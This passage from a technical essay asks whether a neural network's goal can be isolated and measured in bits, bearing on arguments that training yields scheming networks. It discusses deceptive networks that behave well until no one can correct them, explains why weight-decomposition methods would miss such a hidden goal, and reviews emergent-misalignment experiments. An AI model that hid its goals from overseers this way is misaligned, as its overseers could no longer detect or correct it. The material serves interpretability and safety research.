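Another approach is to avoid the problem by training weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero. Each neuron has few connections in or out, so a researcher can trace a behaviour through a short list of weights and count them.

Such a count must include the positions of the weights. If 1% of the weights in a million-weight matrix are nonzero, recording each one's position takes about 8 bits. If each value takes another 8 bits, a circuit of 50 weights takes about 800 bits. Counting this way is easier than deciding how to write down 100 overlapping components, and it doesn't require learning the components first.

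Sparse weights make the overlap between functions easier to see, but a single weight can still serve many functions. In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each neuron is connected to only a small random subset of the inputs, but each of its weights helps to compute the AND of that weight's input with every other input to the neuron. If a neuron has 30 inputs, each of its weights serves 29 functions.

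In a 2026 experiment on two weight-sparse and two dense transformers, a language model wrote a short description of when each weight matters, meaning the inputs on which removing the weight changes the transformer's predictions. The researchers counted a description only if it also held on new text. Between 12% and 31% of the sparse transformers' weights had a single short description that identified their use. The share was lower in the dense transformers, and the gap widened when the researchers discarded unreliable descriptions. This is progress towards assigning weights a purpose, but at least two thirds of the weights in the sparse transformers still had no such description. A short English description also wouldn't mean that a weight takes few bits to encode, because it describes when the weight matters, not how precisely its value must be set.

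Sparse networks also need more neurons to represent the same range of functions, because the number of bits needed to choose among those functions doesn't shrink when most weights are zero. The counting limit helps estimate how many more. If every bit of a dense layer with 8-bit weights were needed to specify its function, a layer with 1% of its weights nonzero would have to be about seven times as wide to store as much information.

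The more serious limitation is that a weight-sparse network is a different network from the existing dense model its developers want to understand. Counting the sparse network's circuits gives the description lengths of its own mechanisms, not the dense model's. Training a sparse network to imitate the dense one wouldn't solve this, because two networks that behave alike on the training data can have different goals, and the simplicity argument is about such networks.

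## Can a goal be picked out as a component at all?

Researchers can divide shared weights among mechanisms if they know what the mechanisms are, but a goal may not be a mechanism. The simplicity argument relies on a network's goal being a part that someone could replace without changing anything else, and a trained network might have no such part.

### A slot and an engine

Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, calls the part of a system that specifies its goal a "goal slot" and the rest a "goal-pursuing engine". The engine includes the system's world model, its reasoning about means and ends, and its other skills. A simple planning program has this structure. It proposes a thousand actions, predicts the outcome of each as a list of numbers, scores each outcome by a weighted sum of those numbers, and takes the action with the highest score. The weights are the goal slot.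 Replacing them would make the program pursue something else just as competently, and counting the goal's bits would be easy.

Hubinger's three-piece network has the same structure, and so do the networks that *Risks from Learned Optimization* describes. Carlsmith thinks most discussion of AI alignment assumes something similar. Writers usually hold the engine fixed when they compare networks with different goals. They imagine gradient descent changing a goal by making a small edit to the slot, with the edit redirecting the whole engine at once.

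A network's goal-directed behaviour might instead come from a mix of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, with its goals and skills not clearly separated. Carlsmith calls this messy goal-directedness and suspects that people fall somewhere between it and a clean separation. People can work out how to do unfamiliar tasks, which takes flexible reasoning. But someone may not want a cookie until she walks past the jar, and she may be honest as a rule without calculating whether honesty serves her aims. Training on very varied tasks favours explicit planning, while pressure to perform quickly on a narrow range of tasks favours habits.

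Carlsmith illustrates how goals and capabilities can mix with two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages so that he can donate them to animal charities. Fred enjoys the work. Bob would probably do the job worse however hard he tried, because his horror would distract him and he would handle the animals more gently. His compassion is part of what he wants and also affects how well he works, so its bits would have to be counted in both his goal and his capabilities. If networks are like Bob, changing a network's goal also changes its capabilities, and no two networks differ only in their goals.

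### Are goals more than patterns of behaviour?

A stronger objection is that a network has no underlying goal to measure. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay for the AI Optimists blog, Belrose and Pope (2024) dispute the claim that training will probably produce a scheming network because more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. They first apply the same reasoning to an experiment with a known result, in which researchers trained a network on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so almost every function that fits the 992 gets nearly all the others wrong. By this reasoning, the network should have memorised its examples and failed on new ones, but it learned to add.

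Belrose and Pope argue that the mistake is treating every possibility as equally likely. They reject that assumption in general, but consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted version, which applies only to whatever is fundamental in an explanation. If a network had a goal slot, the slot's contents would qualify because they would explain the network's behaviour, so counting goals would be legitimate even though counting functions is not. Belrose and Pope therefore also argue against goal realism, their name for the belief that such a slot exists. Their alternative, goal reductionism, is that a network learns many habits triggered by particular contexts, which people may then find it convenient to summarise as a goal.

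One of their arguments is that goal slots are inefficient. An engine that could serve any goal must keep information that is useless for its present one, and it can't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. Training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable modules. This is a good reason to doubt that a narrowly trained network has a clean slot. The argument is weaker for a network trained on thousands of tasks with different aims, since such a network needs much of that flexibility anyway.

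Belrose and Pope also argue that a component can score plans without determining what the system pursues. In their example, a hospital system asks a language model for $N$ plans for an operation, and a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. This selection makes any plan at most $N$ times as likely as it was under the language model. With a thousand samples, a plan that the language model proposes once in a trillion tries has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of being chosen. The system's behavior therefore depends partly on which plans the language model tends to propose. With a very large $N$, they expect plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. Someone could identify the objective in this system and count its bits, but those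 bits wouldn't describe what the system tends to bring about.

Belrose and Pope's last example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but in its pond, snapping at small black dots catches the same flies. Fodor thought that one of these must be the frog's real target and that natural selection could not settle which. Belrose and Pope follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in denying that there is a fact about which is the real target. "Flies" and "small black dots" could have different description lengths, so if the frog has no exact target, its goal has no exact length either, only the length of whichever description a person chooses.

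### What the replies rescue

Steven Byrnes answered in the comments that counting goals and measuring their simplicity amount to the same thing. A program that contains only the words "the goal is", followed by whatever happens to be in memory, is shorter than one that spells out a particular goal. If the intended goal needs twenty exact bits, leaving them unspecified makes the program twenty bits shorter, and those bits could take about a million different values. Both methods therefore give odds of about a million to one against the intended goal, before considering whether the other values would do as well in training.

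The replies also point out that the addition example counts functions when it should count the networks that implement them. In a space of 100-bit programs, a rule that takes 30 bits leaves 70 free, so $2^{70}$ programs implement it. A lookup table that takes 90 bits leaves 10 free, so only $2^{10}$ programs contain the table, including all those that use the spare bits to answer new problems in odd ways. Counting programs therefore predicts that the network will learn to add. This answers the addition example well, but Byrnes's program has a line for its goal. He has shown that the counting argument works for networks with a slot for a goal, not that trained networks have one. He also assumes a powerful system that can already plan and deceive, and doubts that scheming is a good way to think about current language models. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, takes up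 the argument again.

Goal reductionism has trouble explaining human goals. When someone books a flight because she wants to visit New York, her representation of being there is part of why she booked. Networks could have such representations too. A goal can therefore be more than a summary of past behaviour, even without a slot in which any other representation would work equally well.

Belrose and Pope make another point, which the replies don't refute. If "simple" means having a short description in a code that gives likely networks short codewords, then simple goals are likely by definition, and intuitions about which goals sound simple are no evidence of which are likely. Carlsmith makes the same distinction and calls this kind of simplicity "trivial". The volume code, which gives short descriptions to behaviours that fill a lot of weight space, is such a code if training is close to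 random sampling. Anyone who uses it has to measure the volumes before claiming that gold coins are a simpler goal than honesty.

### One policy, many planners and rewards

Even if a system has a goal, its behaviour may not reveal it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* for an observer who knows everything the system would do. They wanted to know whether an AI system could learn what people want by watching them, given that people make systematic mistakes.

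A policy $\pi$ describes a person's behaviour by giving an action for every state of the world. A reward function $R$ gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. A planner $p$ is a function that turns any reward function into a policy, so it includes all the person's skill and biases. A planner and a reward function explain the policy if $p(R) = \pi$.

Any reward function can explain any policy $\pi$ if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$. Further observation can't help, because the observer already knows the whole policy. Acting on the wrong reward may do great harm. Whatever the observer does, some reward function consistent with the policy makes that choice at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

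Armstrong and Mindermann show that this result, unlike most of its kind, still applies when one prefers simple explanations. For example, a sensible explanation of a chess player's moves might be that the player tries to win but keeps falling for the same trap. The table compares that explanation with three degenerate ones, which always fit.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the player | Where the policy's bits are |
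|---|---|---|---|
| Plays well but misses the trap | Winning | She wants to win and makes a mistake | Divided between the two |
| Ignores the reward and outputs $\pi$ | Zero for everything | She wants nothing | Planner |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the move that $\pi$ makes, 0 for others | She wants to make exactly these moves | Reward |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the move that $\pi$ makes, 0 for others | She hates every move she makes | Reward |

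The degenerate explanations are nearly as short as any explanation can be. Given any planner and reward that fit, a short program can run the planner on the reward to get the policy. Another short program can wrap that policy in a planner that ignores its reward. Adding these programs to the shortest explanation, whatever it is, produces the degenerate one, so

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(p, R) + c \quad \text{for every pair with } p(R) = \pi.$$

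Here $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, $p_\pi$ is the planner that ignores its reward, and $c$ is the few extra bits that the conversion takes in a reasonable programming language. The same reasoning applies to the other two degenerate pairs.

Reversing the sign of a goal also adds little to the description length. Suppose a planner $-p$ reverses its reward and then does what $p$ would do. Giving it the reversed reward $-R$ produces the original policy, because the two reversals cancel. The explanation "she wants to win and plays fairly well" therefore has almost the same description length as "she wants to lose and is terrible at losing".

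The table shows that a total description length is little guide to the goal's share of it. If the player's policy takes a million bits to describe, the goal's share is close to zero in one degenerate explanation and close to a million bits in another, though the totals differ by at most a few bits.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. They point out that the sensible explanation has to state the exact size of every bias. For example, thinking of an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that people disagree, across cultures and even with themselves, about what counts as a mistake. These arguments show that the sensible explanation is long, but not that a shorter one exists. If the player's moves really come from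 a planner working towards a goal, describing both might be the shortest way to produce her moves. The sensible explanation and the degenerate ones would then be within $c$ bits of each other, and which was shorter could depend on the programming language.

The same trick works on physics, where someone could put the entire history of the universe into its starting conditions and add laws that do nothing. Few people conclude from this that physicists can't tell laws from starting conditions, because physicists can change the starting conditions of an experiment and see which regularities stay the same. How much the division matters depends on what it is used for. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance treats something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it, and any of the explanations in the table would predict the chess player equally well. *Preferences as an instinctive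 stance* contrasts this with looking for a person's preferences in order to satisfy them, and for that purpose the wrong explanation could be disastrous.

### What the weights add

A planner gives a policy for every reward, but behaviour shows only the policy for one of them. Someone who has the weights can test other rewards. If replacing a candidate goal component with one for gold coins makes the network collect gold coins competently, the network does not ignore its reward. Weights therefore provide evidence that behaviour alone cannot, and the theorem does not apply to someone who uses them this way.

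The experiment needs a candidate for the goal component. Any vector $G$ of the same length as the trained weights $\theta^*$ splits them exactly into $G$ and $\theta^* - G$, so requiring the parts to add up rules nothing out. Also requiring minimality and removability rules out many splits, but it favours parts that the network uses at different times, which may not be the parts a person would call goal and planner.

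The sign problem also returns in a small way, because a rank-one matrix doesn't change if both its directions change sign ($UV^\top = (-U)(-V)^\top$). A subcomponent alone therefore doesn't show whether a high reading means that a plan is good or bad. Later weights can settle this by showing whether the reading makes the network more or less likely to choose the plan, if the researcher assumes that networks generally choose what they favour. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, because observation can't supply them. This one is mild, but a researcher would need a more contentious one to decide whether something like Bob's compassion belongs to the goal or the engine.

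For parameter decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, and say that a network without this kind of modularity could not be decomposed. Goals may therefore be a hard case, depending on when a network uses its goal. Nobody has tried the methods on a network with a known goal, so what follows is reasoning from their formulas.

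### A goal in use on every input

Imagine that a network has a goal component of rank one that it needs on every input, and that it also has another rank-one part, unrelated to the goal, that it always needs. Under the formula of Braun and colleagues, the bits per input are

$$\text{apart: } 2\alpha + 2\log_2 C, \qquad \text{together: } 2\alpha + \log_2 C.$$

Merging saves $\log_2 C$ bits, or 10 bits with 1,024 components. Because $2\alpha$ appears in both totals, no setting of $\alpha$ keeps the parts separate. The goal therefore merges with this part and everything else the network always uses. The goal's direction still counts toward the merged component's rank, but the formula doesn't identify which direction it is.

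Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model into about 10,000 components. With that many components and $\alpha$ at 10, the general merging rule joins an always-active part to any part that the network needs at more than 43% of tokens, including the subcomponents that direct attention to recent words, which are important at nearly every token. If that model had a goal that it used at every token, the shortest description would list the goal and attention to recent words as one component.

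The penalty on frequent use, $s\log_2(1+s)$ for a subcomponent needed at $s$ tokens in a batch, would not separate them. If the network needs two subcomponents at all 1,024 tokens of a batch, their total penalty is about 20,480, and replacing them with two mixtures of their directions that add up to the same matrix leaves it unchanged. The penalty makes a difference only if the goal can split into pieces that the network needs at different tokens. Eight pieces, each needed at an eighth of the tokens, would have a smaller total penalty than one subcomponent needed at all of them. For the split to work, the activations that the goal reads must differ enough between contexts for each piece to do nothing outside its own contexts.

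If the goal's weights can be split by subject, the goal breaks up into pieces such as "be accurate about code" and "be accurate about medicine". The network needs each piece on 12.5% of tokens, which is below the 43% threshold, so the pieces no longer merge with the always-active parts. The penalty would thus separate the goal from the rest of the network by turning it into local rules. Belrose and Pope might say that the network only ever had local rules. But the penalty would favour the same split in a network that did have a single goal, if its weights happened to allow it, so finding the rules would not show that Belrose and Pope were right.

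### A goal that acts only outside the data

A network might instead behave well until it sees evidence that nobody can correct it any longer, and then pursue something else. If the data used for the decomposition contains no such evidence, the weights behind the change of behaviour never affect the output on that data, so their correct causal importance there is 0.

The methods would put these weights in different places, and none would label them as a goal:

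- In the attribution-based method, a component holding only these weights would have an attribution near zero and almost never be among the top $k$. The weights still have to appear somewhere, because the components must add up to the network, but the faithfulness loss doesn't favour keeping them together.
- In the stochastic method, they could sit in subcomponents with an importance of 0, or in small amounts inside subcomponents that do other jobs, if the amounts were too small to matter there.
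- In the adversarial method, they could also go into the remainder. The penalty on its size encourages training to move them into subcomponents, but these would still never be necessary.

Such a goal has a length of zero by the usage-bit count. Its subcomponents would also be missing from a count of live subcomponents like the one for the language model.

Training can reward a decomposition for keeping a goal that acts rarely, but not for keeping one that never acts in the data, because removing that one adds no error. Suppose that removing a rare goal adds 5 to the error at each token where it acts, while marking it as important adds 0.01 to the penalty there. The loss averages both amounts over the data, so if the goal acts half as often, both averages halve and keeping it is still worthwhile. Rarity makes the goal harder to learn in practice, because few batches contain an example.

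Researchers could therefore change the result by changing the data. If they added texts that set off the hidden goal at 1% of tokens, the goal would be important there and could become a component of its own, separate from the always-active parts. With $\alpha$ at 10 and 10,000 components, describing it would take about 0.23 bits per token on average instead of none, even though the network was the same. But researchers would need to know which texts to add, and if they already knew what set off the goal, they would have found most of what they were looking for.

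Hubinger's deceptive network may not fit this case, because it uses its goal during training to decide to behave. Removing the goal might remove its reason to behave, and the goal would then be important on every input and merge with the planning machinery. Yet the network would behave the same way in training if its goal were hydrogen instead of gold coins. The methods compare the network with and without a component, but they don't swap in a different one. They could therefore show that the network needs some goal without showing which one it has.

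### A pointer to a concept

Hubinger's pointer and Carlsmith's "go for that" suggest that a goal could be only a link between a concept and the part of the network that scores plans. The world model already contains the concept, such as honesty, and a rank-one matrix reads that concept's direction and passes the result to the scoring part. If the matrix is 1,000 by 1,000, storing its two vectors takes 16,000 bits at 8 bits per number. Given the concepts and the scoring machinery, the link's marginal bits are only those needed to specify which concept it reads.

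The number of bits needed to point at a concept depends on how the network stores its concepts. Carlsmith imagines a database in which pleasure is the 15th entry and wabi-sabi the 125,355th. Pointing at pleasure then takes about 4 bits and pointing at wabi-sabi about 17. But he notes that this requires simpler concepts to have shorter addresses, and nobody has explained why they should. In the weights, each pointer is a direction with the same number of coordinates. The attribution-based formula assigns $\alpha + \log_2 C$ bits to both, so it would not capture the difference that the simplicity argument depends on.

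The pointer also doesn't work by itself. With all the other weights at zero, the network can't detect honesty or score plans, so it pursues no goal. Any set of components that passes the removal test on an input where the goal matters must also include the concept and the planner. If the network needs the pointer exactly when it plans, the shortest description merges the pointer with the planner, just as it merges two parts that are always active.

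Even a method that kept the pointer separate would find only part of what determines the goal. If further training changed what the network's concept of honesty refers to, the network would pursue a different goal, even though the pointer's weights and the number of bits needed to describe them could stay the same.

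## How could a goal's share of description length be measured?

The most direct test would be to train a network with a known goal, decompose its weights, and see whether the goal appears as a component and how many bits it takes. No published study seems to have done this. Researchers have used parameter decomposition on toy networks and on language models trained to predict text, but nobody knows what goals, if any, those language models have. The closest evidence comes from experiments on networks whose goal or disposition is roughly known, though most of these experiments examined activations rather than weights.

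### A maze network with two destinations

Langosco and colleagues trained a network with 3.5 million parameters to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 region in the top-right corner. In new mazes, where the cheese can be anywhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for these two goals inside the network.

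Researchers ran a maze-solving network on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71% of them. Three distances, including the one from that square to the cheese, predicted its choice 82% of the time, and it was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close. Measuring the bits in this network's goal would therefore mean measuring two goals and a rule for switching between them, even though its developers rewarded only one.

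About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. In 11 of them, the high values mark the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced these 11 channels with the values they take in a different maze. The network's most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the different maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768, often sent the network to the matching part of the maze.

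Naming one activation out of 32,768 takes 15 bits, but that probably doesn't measure the goal. The edit changes where the network represents the cheese as being, not the weights that turn a cheese location into moves towards it. If the network has a goal component, it is probably among those weights. The edit also worked only partly. On small mazes, the average probability of the moves along the path to the chosen square was 0.65 with one activation changed and 0.70 with all 11 channels edited. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have other cheese-seeking circuits that the researchers hadn't found.

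Their interventions also each worked in only one direction. They computed how activations change when cheese is present. Subtracting that change made the network much less likely to move towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. For the corner, only adding the corresponding change worked. A test that only adds or only subtracts can therefore miss a goal.

### Dispositions trained into language models

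Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a well-behaved language model further on 6,000 examples of insecure code can make it praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other subjects. Most of this effect disappears if the same code comes with the explanation that it is for a security course. The model acquires a disposition rather than a goal in the full sense, but researchers know roughly when it arose and what caused it.

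*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) looked for the disposition in a 14-billion-parameter model before any such training. The model read the same response after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected only the description of the speaker. Across four unrelated subjects, the differences fell largely in the same few directions.

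Removing those directions from the activations throughout later training cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, with no further training, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. The model apparently already had a representation of the reckless speaker, and training mainly had to make use of it. That fits Carlsmith's point that a goal may take few bits to specify once the model has the concept. However, the result comes from a single model, and Nadaf leaves open where the directions came from.

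Removing the same directions from the weight updates during training, however, had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%). Nadaf also edited the weights after training in three ways, none of which removed the disposition. After the sharpest of these edits, misalignment returned at the same dose that triggers it in the unedited model, and about 97% of the activation pattern behind it had formed again in the directions the edit had cleared. The intervention that did prevent misalignment also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so it did not separate the disposition from the skill.

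Nadaf built eight directions in weight space from the weight changes of models that had become misaligned, then measured how sharply the error rises along them. The total curvature was 6.9 times that of eight random directions. If the bits needed to specify a number grow with half the logarithm of the curvature, setting the weights along each direction takes about 1.4 more bits than along a random one, or no more than about a dozen for all eight. This estimate covers only the extra precision, not the description length of the disposition, and the link between these weight directions and the activation directions is only partly established. Even so, researchers can measure how precisely the weights behind a disposition must be set.

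*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a way to get candidate directions without knowing what the training taught. Minder and colleagues run the original model and the further-trained one on ordinary text, average each model's activations at each of the first five tokens, and subtract the original model's averages from the further-trained model's. The subject of the training can be identified from the difference even though the text is unrelated to it, and adding more of the difference to the model pushes its answers towards that subject. A researcher could look for weights that write along this direction. But a change that appears on all text may come from weights that are always in use, which decomposition methods tend to merge with everything else.

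### Two networks that differ in what they pursue

Mazes are a good setting in which to attempt the measurement because a researcher can choose the goal, train many networks with little compute and see immediately where they go. She first trains one network on mazes that contain either a piece of cheese or a coin, rewarding it for reaching the object, so that it learns to recognise both objects and find its way around. She then makes copies of the network and trains them further on mazes that contain both objects, rewarding one copy for reaching the cheese and another for reaching the coin.

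The copies need to start from the same weights. Networks trained from different random weights may use different neurons for the same job, so a component moved from one to the other would read and write the wrong directions. She can test whether components transfer by training a third copy, also rewarded for cheese but on different mazes. If the two cheese networks get lost when she swaps their navigation components, she can't learn anything about goals from a swap between the cheese network and the coin network.

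Both networks must reach their own targets equally often and by equally short routes. If the cheese network succeeds in 97% of mazes and the coin network in 85%, part of any difference in their description lengths is due to skill. The objects should also appear everywhere in the maze during training, so that neither network learns to head for a location instead of its object, as the network studied by Mini and colleagues did. If the cheese network goes for the coin in a fifth of new mazes, it has a mixture of goals, and there is no single goal whose description length can be measured.

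If the copies start from a network that can already navigate, the result is the goal's marginal bits, which Hubinger's comparison needs. Real training might settle on a goal before the network can navigate, so the researcher could also make the copies at several points during the initial training. If the gap between cheese and coins depends heavily on when she makes the copies, a single number for the gap is misleading.

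### Squares where the goals agree and squares where they don't

The network needs its goal to choose a move at a junction with cheese on the left and a coin on the right, but probably not in a corridor with one way forward, where both goals lead to the same move. The decomposition needs data from both kinds of square. If the data contained only squares where the goals conflict, the network would always be using its goal, and the decomposition would merge the goal with the parts of the network that handle movement.

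Under the merging rule of Braun and colleagues, with 1,024 components and $\alpha$ at 10, the goal would stay separate from that machinery if conflicts made up 30% of the data but merge with it if they made up 60%. The researcher chooses this proportion, so she should repeat the decomposition at several values. The grouping may change, but the rank-one subcomponents needed only at conflicts should stay much the same. If they don't, the count reflects her choice of mazes rather than the network's goal.

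Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model on a subset of its data as a cheaper way to answer a narrow question. That would work for finding which weights matter at junctions, but the count would leave out anything the subset never uses. A useful check comes from a property they want every decomposition to have. Let $S_1$ be the components needed at a corridor square $x_1$ and $S_2$ those needed at a junction $x_2$. Running the network with both sets should still give the right move at each square:

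$$f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_2).$$

If the junction components spoil the network's moves in corridors, the two sets don't describe parts of one network, and subtracting one count from the other is meaningless.

### Swapping components

Call the cheese network's weights $\theta_A$, the coin network's weights $\theta_B$, and the candidate goal components $G_A$ and $G_B$. The test is to run the network with weights

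$$\theta_A - G_A + G_B$$

and measure how often it chooses the coin at junctions and how often it reaches whatever it is heading for. If it now chooses coins in 95% of junctions and succeeds as often as before, the candidates determine what it pursues but not how well. The swap must also work in the other direction, given how lopsided the maze interventions were.

Swapping the whole difference between the networks always passes this test because it turns one network into the other. The researcher therefore has to look for the smallest set of components that passes, but that set can be misleadingly small, as it was for the pronoun predictions. She should require the swap to work while an adversary removes components that the decomposition marks as unneeded. If the smallest set keeps growing as the adversary searches harder, she has only a lower limit on the goal's description length.

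A swap could also pass the test for the wrong reason. If $G_B$ makes the network mistake coins for cheese, the network will head for coins as skillfully as before, but the swapped part is part of how it recognizes objects. To detect this, the researcher could train the original network to name the object in front of it as well as to move. If the swapped network calls coins cheese, she has changed how it recognizes objects. If it doesn't, she has better evidence that she has found a goal.

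Nadaf's failed weight edits suggest another check, which is to train the swapped network a little further on corridors, where both goals lead to the same moves. If the network quickly goes back to seeking cheese, the swap suppressed the old goal without removing it, and the bits that encode it are still somewhere in the weights.

Perhaps no set will pass, because every swap that redirects the network also makes it less competent, as Carlsmith's messy picture of goals would predict. If the swap between the two cheese networks had worked, that would be a real finding about the network. The researcher should then report that the goal has no separate share, rather than count the bits of the least damaging set.

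### Counting by drawing at random

The storage bits are easy to calculate, but at a fixed precision they would be the same for the cheese goal and the coin goal if both were rank-one components of the same matrix. The marginal bits are more informative, and in a small network the researcher could estimate them by sampling.

She keeps all the other components fixed, fills in the goal component's numbers at random, and tests what the network does. If a share $q$ of the random fillings makes it pursue cheese competently, then under a code based on the volume of weight space the cheese goal takes

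$$-\log_2 q \ \text{bits}.$$

Suppose that out of 100,000 random fillings, 400 produce a competent cheese-seeker and 100 a competent coin-seeker. The cheese goal then takes about 8 bits and the coin goal about 10, with a sampling uncertainty of about 0.16 bits in the 2-bit gap. The calculation counts how often each goal turns up, so it doesn't need to assume that each bit halves a goal's chance. It doesn't show whether training favours the goals that turn up most often in random weights, but the researcher could test that by training many copies without favouring either object and counting how many end up with each goal.

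If none of the 100,000 fillings works, she learns only that the goal probably takes more than about 15 bits. She would then have to estimate the volume from how much noise the component tolerates, as Hinton and van Camp's method does, and errors of a few bits would be hard to avoid.

The result also depends on how widely she spreads the random numbers. Doubling the spread adds about one bit for every independent direction that the goal constrains. If both goals constrain the same number of directions, the extra bits cancel in the gap. If the gap changes when she doubles the spread, she needs a reason to prefer one spread, and the most defensible choice is probably the range of values that training produces. She also has to decide what counts as pursuing cheese, and the gap should be about the same whether the threshold is 80% or 95% of junctions.

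### Would a second researcher get the same number?

Cao and colleagues point out that a weight matrix generally has many possible decompositions. The measurement is therefore of little use until someone repeats it with different settings.

| What varies | Why the count could change | Result that would make it meaningless |
|---|---|---|
| Random start of the networks | Training can write the same goal into different weights | The spread between networks with the same goal is larger than the gap between goals |
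| Random start of the decomposition | The same matrix has many decompositions | Repeated runs mark different weights as the goal, with different ranks |
| $\alpha$ | A lower value merges more parts | The goal's rank rises steadily as $\alpha$ falls |
| Strength of the adversary | A longer search makes more subcomponents necessary | The count never levels off |
| Number of subcomponents available | Spare ones could split the goal | The goal's pieces multiply as more become available |

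Variation between networks may be the hardest problem to overcome. Suppose the gap between the goals is 2 bits and the measured length of a single goal varies by about 3 bits from one network to the next. Reducing the uncertainty in the gap to half a bit would take about 70 networks for each goal, which is feasible for small maze networks but not for large language models. This variation may also be why the first useful result would be a ratio, such as the goal taking a thousandth of the bits that navigation takes, since a ratio that extreme would be detectable even in very noisy measurements.

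Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they don't have a satisfying answer to how robust a decomposition needs to be against the adversary. They suggest asking only for robustness to the removals that someone might realistically want to perform. In this experiment the researcher knows these removals, because she will swap particular components on maze inputs. She can focus the adversary on those swaps instead of requiring the network to survive every combination.

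Grouping also limits the adversary, which can weaken two separate subcomponents by different amounts but must weaken them together once they form one component of rank two. Bushnaq and colleagues group their subcomponents only after training, which makes their test stricter than it needs to be for a goal of rank two or more. The count might then include subcomponents that the network needs only when half of the goal is missing. If grouping the goal's parts before training greatly lowers the count, the original count was partly a result of grouping them afterwards.

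### Decomposing only the difference

Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest applying their method to a "weight diff", the change that further training makes to a model's weights. Cao and colleagues propose a similar use of their own method as future work. The idea suits this problem because the cheese and coin networks are mostly the same, and a decomposition of the difference would leave out what they share.

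It measures the length of the new network given the whole old network, $L(\theta_{\text{new}} \mid \theta_{\text{old}})$. This differs from a goal's marginal bits because the old network may already have a goal. If that network already pursues cheese, learning to pursue cheese requires almost no change and learning to pursue coins requires more, so the coin goal would look more complicated only because of where training started.

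Taking the difference in both directions removes this problem in principle. The chain rule for description lengths gives

$$L(\theta_A \mid \theta_B) - L(\theta_B \mid \theta_A) = L(\theta_A) - L(\theta_B),$$

and the right-hand side is the gap that the simplicity argument needs. But the two differences, $\theta_A - \theta_B$ and $\theta_B - \theta_A$, contain the same numbers with opposite signs. Any split of one into components is also a split of the other, with the same ranks. At a fixed number of bits per weight, the lengths are therefore equal and the gap is zero, even if one goal is far simpler. The method could detect a gap only through precision, by measuring how much rounding of the difference each network tolerates.

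Most of a weight difference may also have nothing to do with the goal. Nadaf compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code framed as educational, and the two steps' effects on the tendency to give misaligned answers had a correlation of 0.99 across prompts. The part that depended on the framing was about 7% as large as the part they shared. A researcher could estimate this unrelated change by training the cheese network further on cheese and decomposing the resulting weight difference. If that difference takes as many bits to describe as the change from cheese to coins, the method is counting the side effects of training.

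Bushnaq and colleagues describe another use of differences, expressing a training update in terms of the subcomponents the model already has. Part of the update strengthens or weakens existing subcomponents, and the rest is new. In their language model, changing the strength of five existing subcomponents would take about 117 bits, while writing one new subcomponent into an MLP matrix would take 30,720. If a change of goal mostly changed the strengths of existing subcomponents, that would support the view that goals are short pointers to things the network already contains. If most of the change fell outside the existing subcomponents, either that view would be wrong for that network or the decomposition would have missed the parts that the goal uses.
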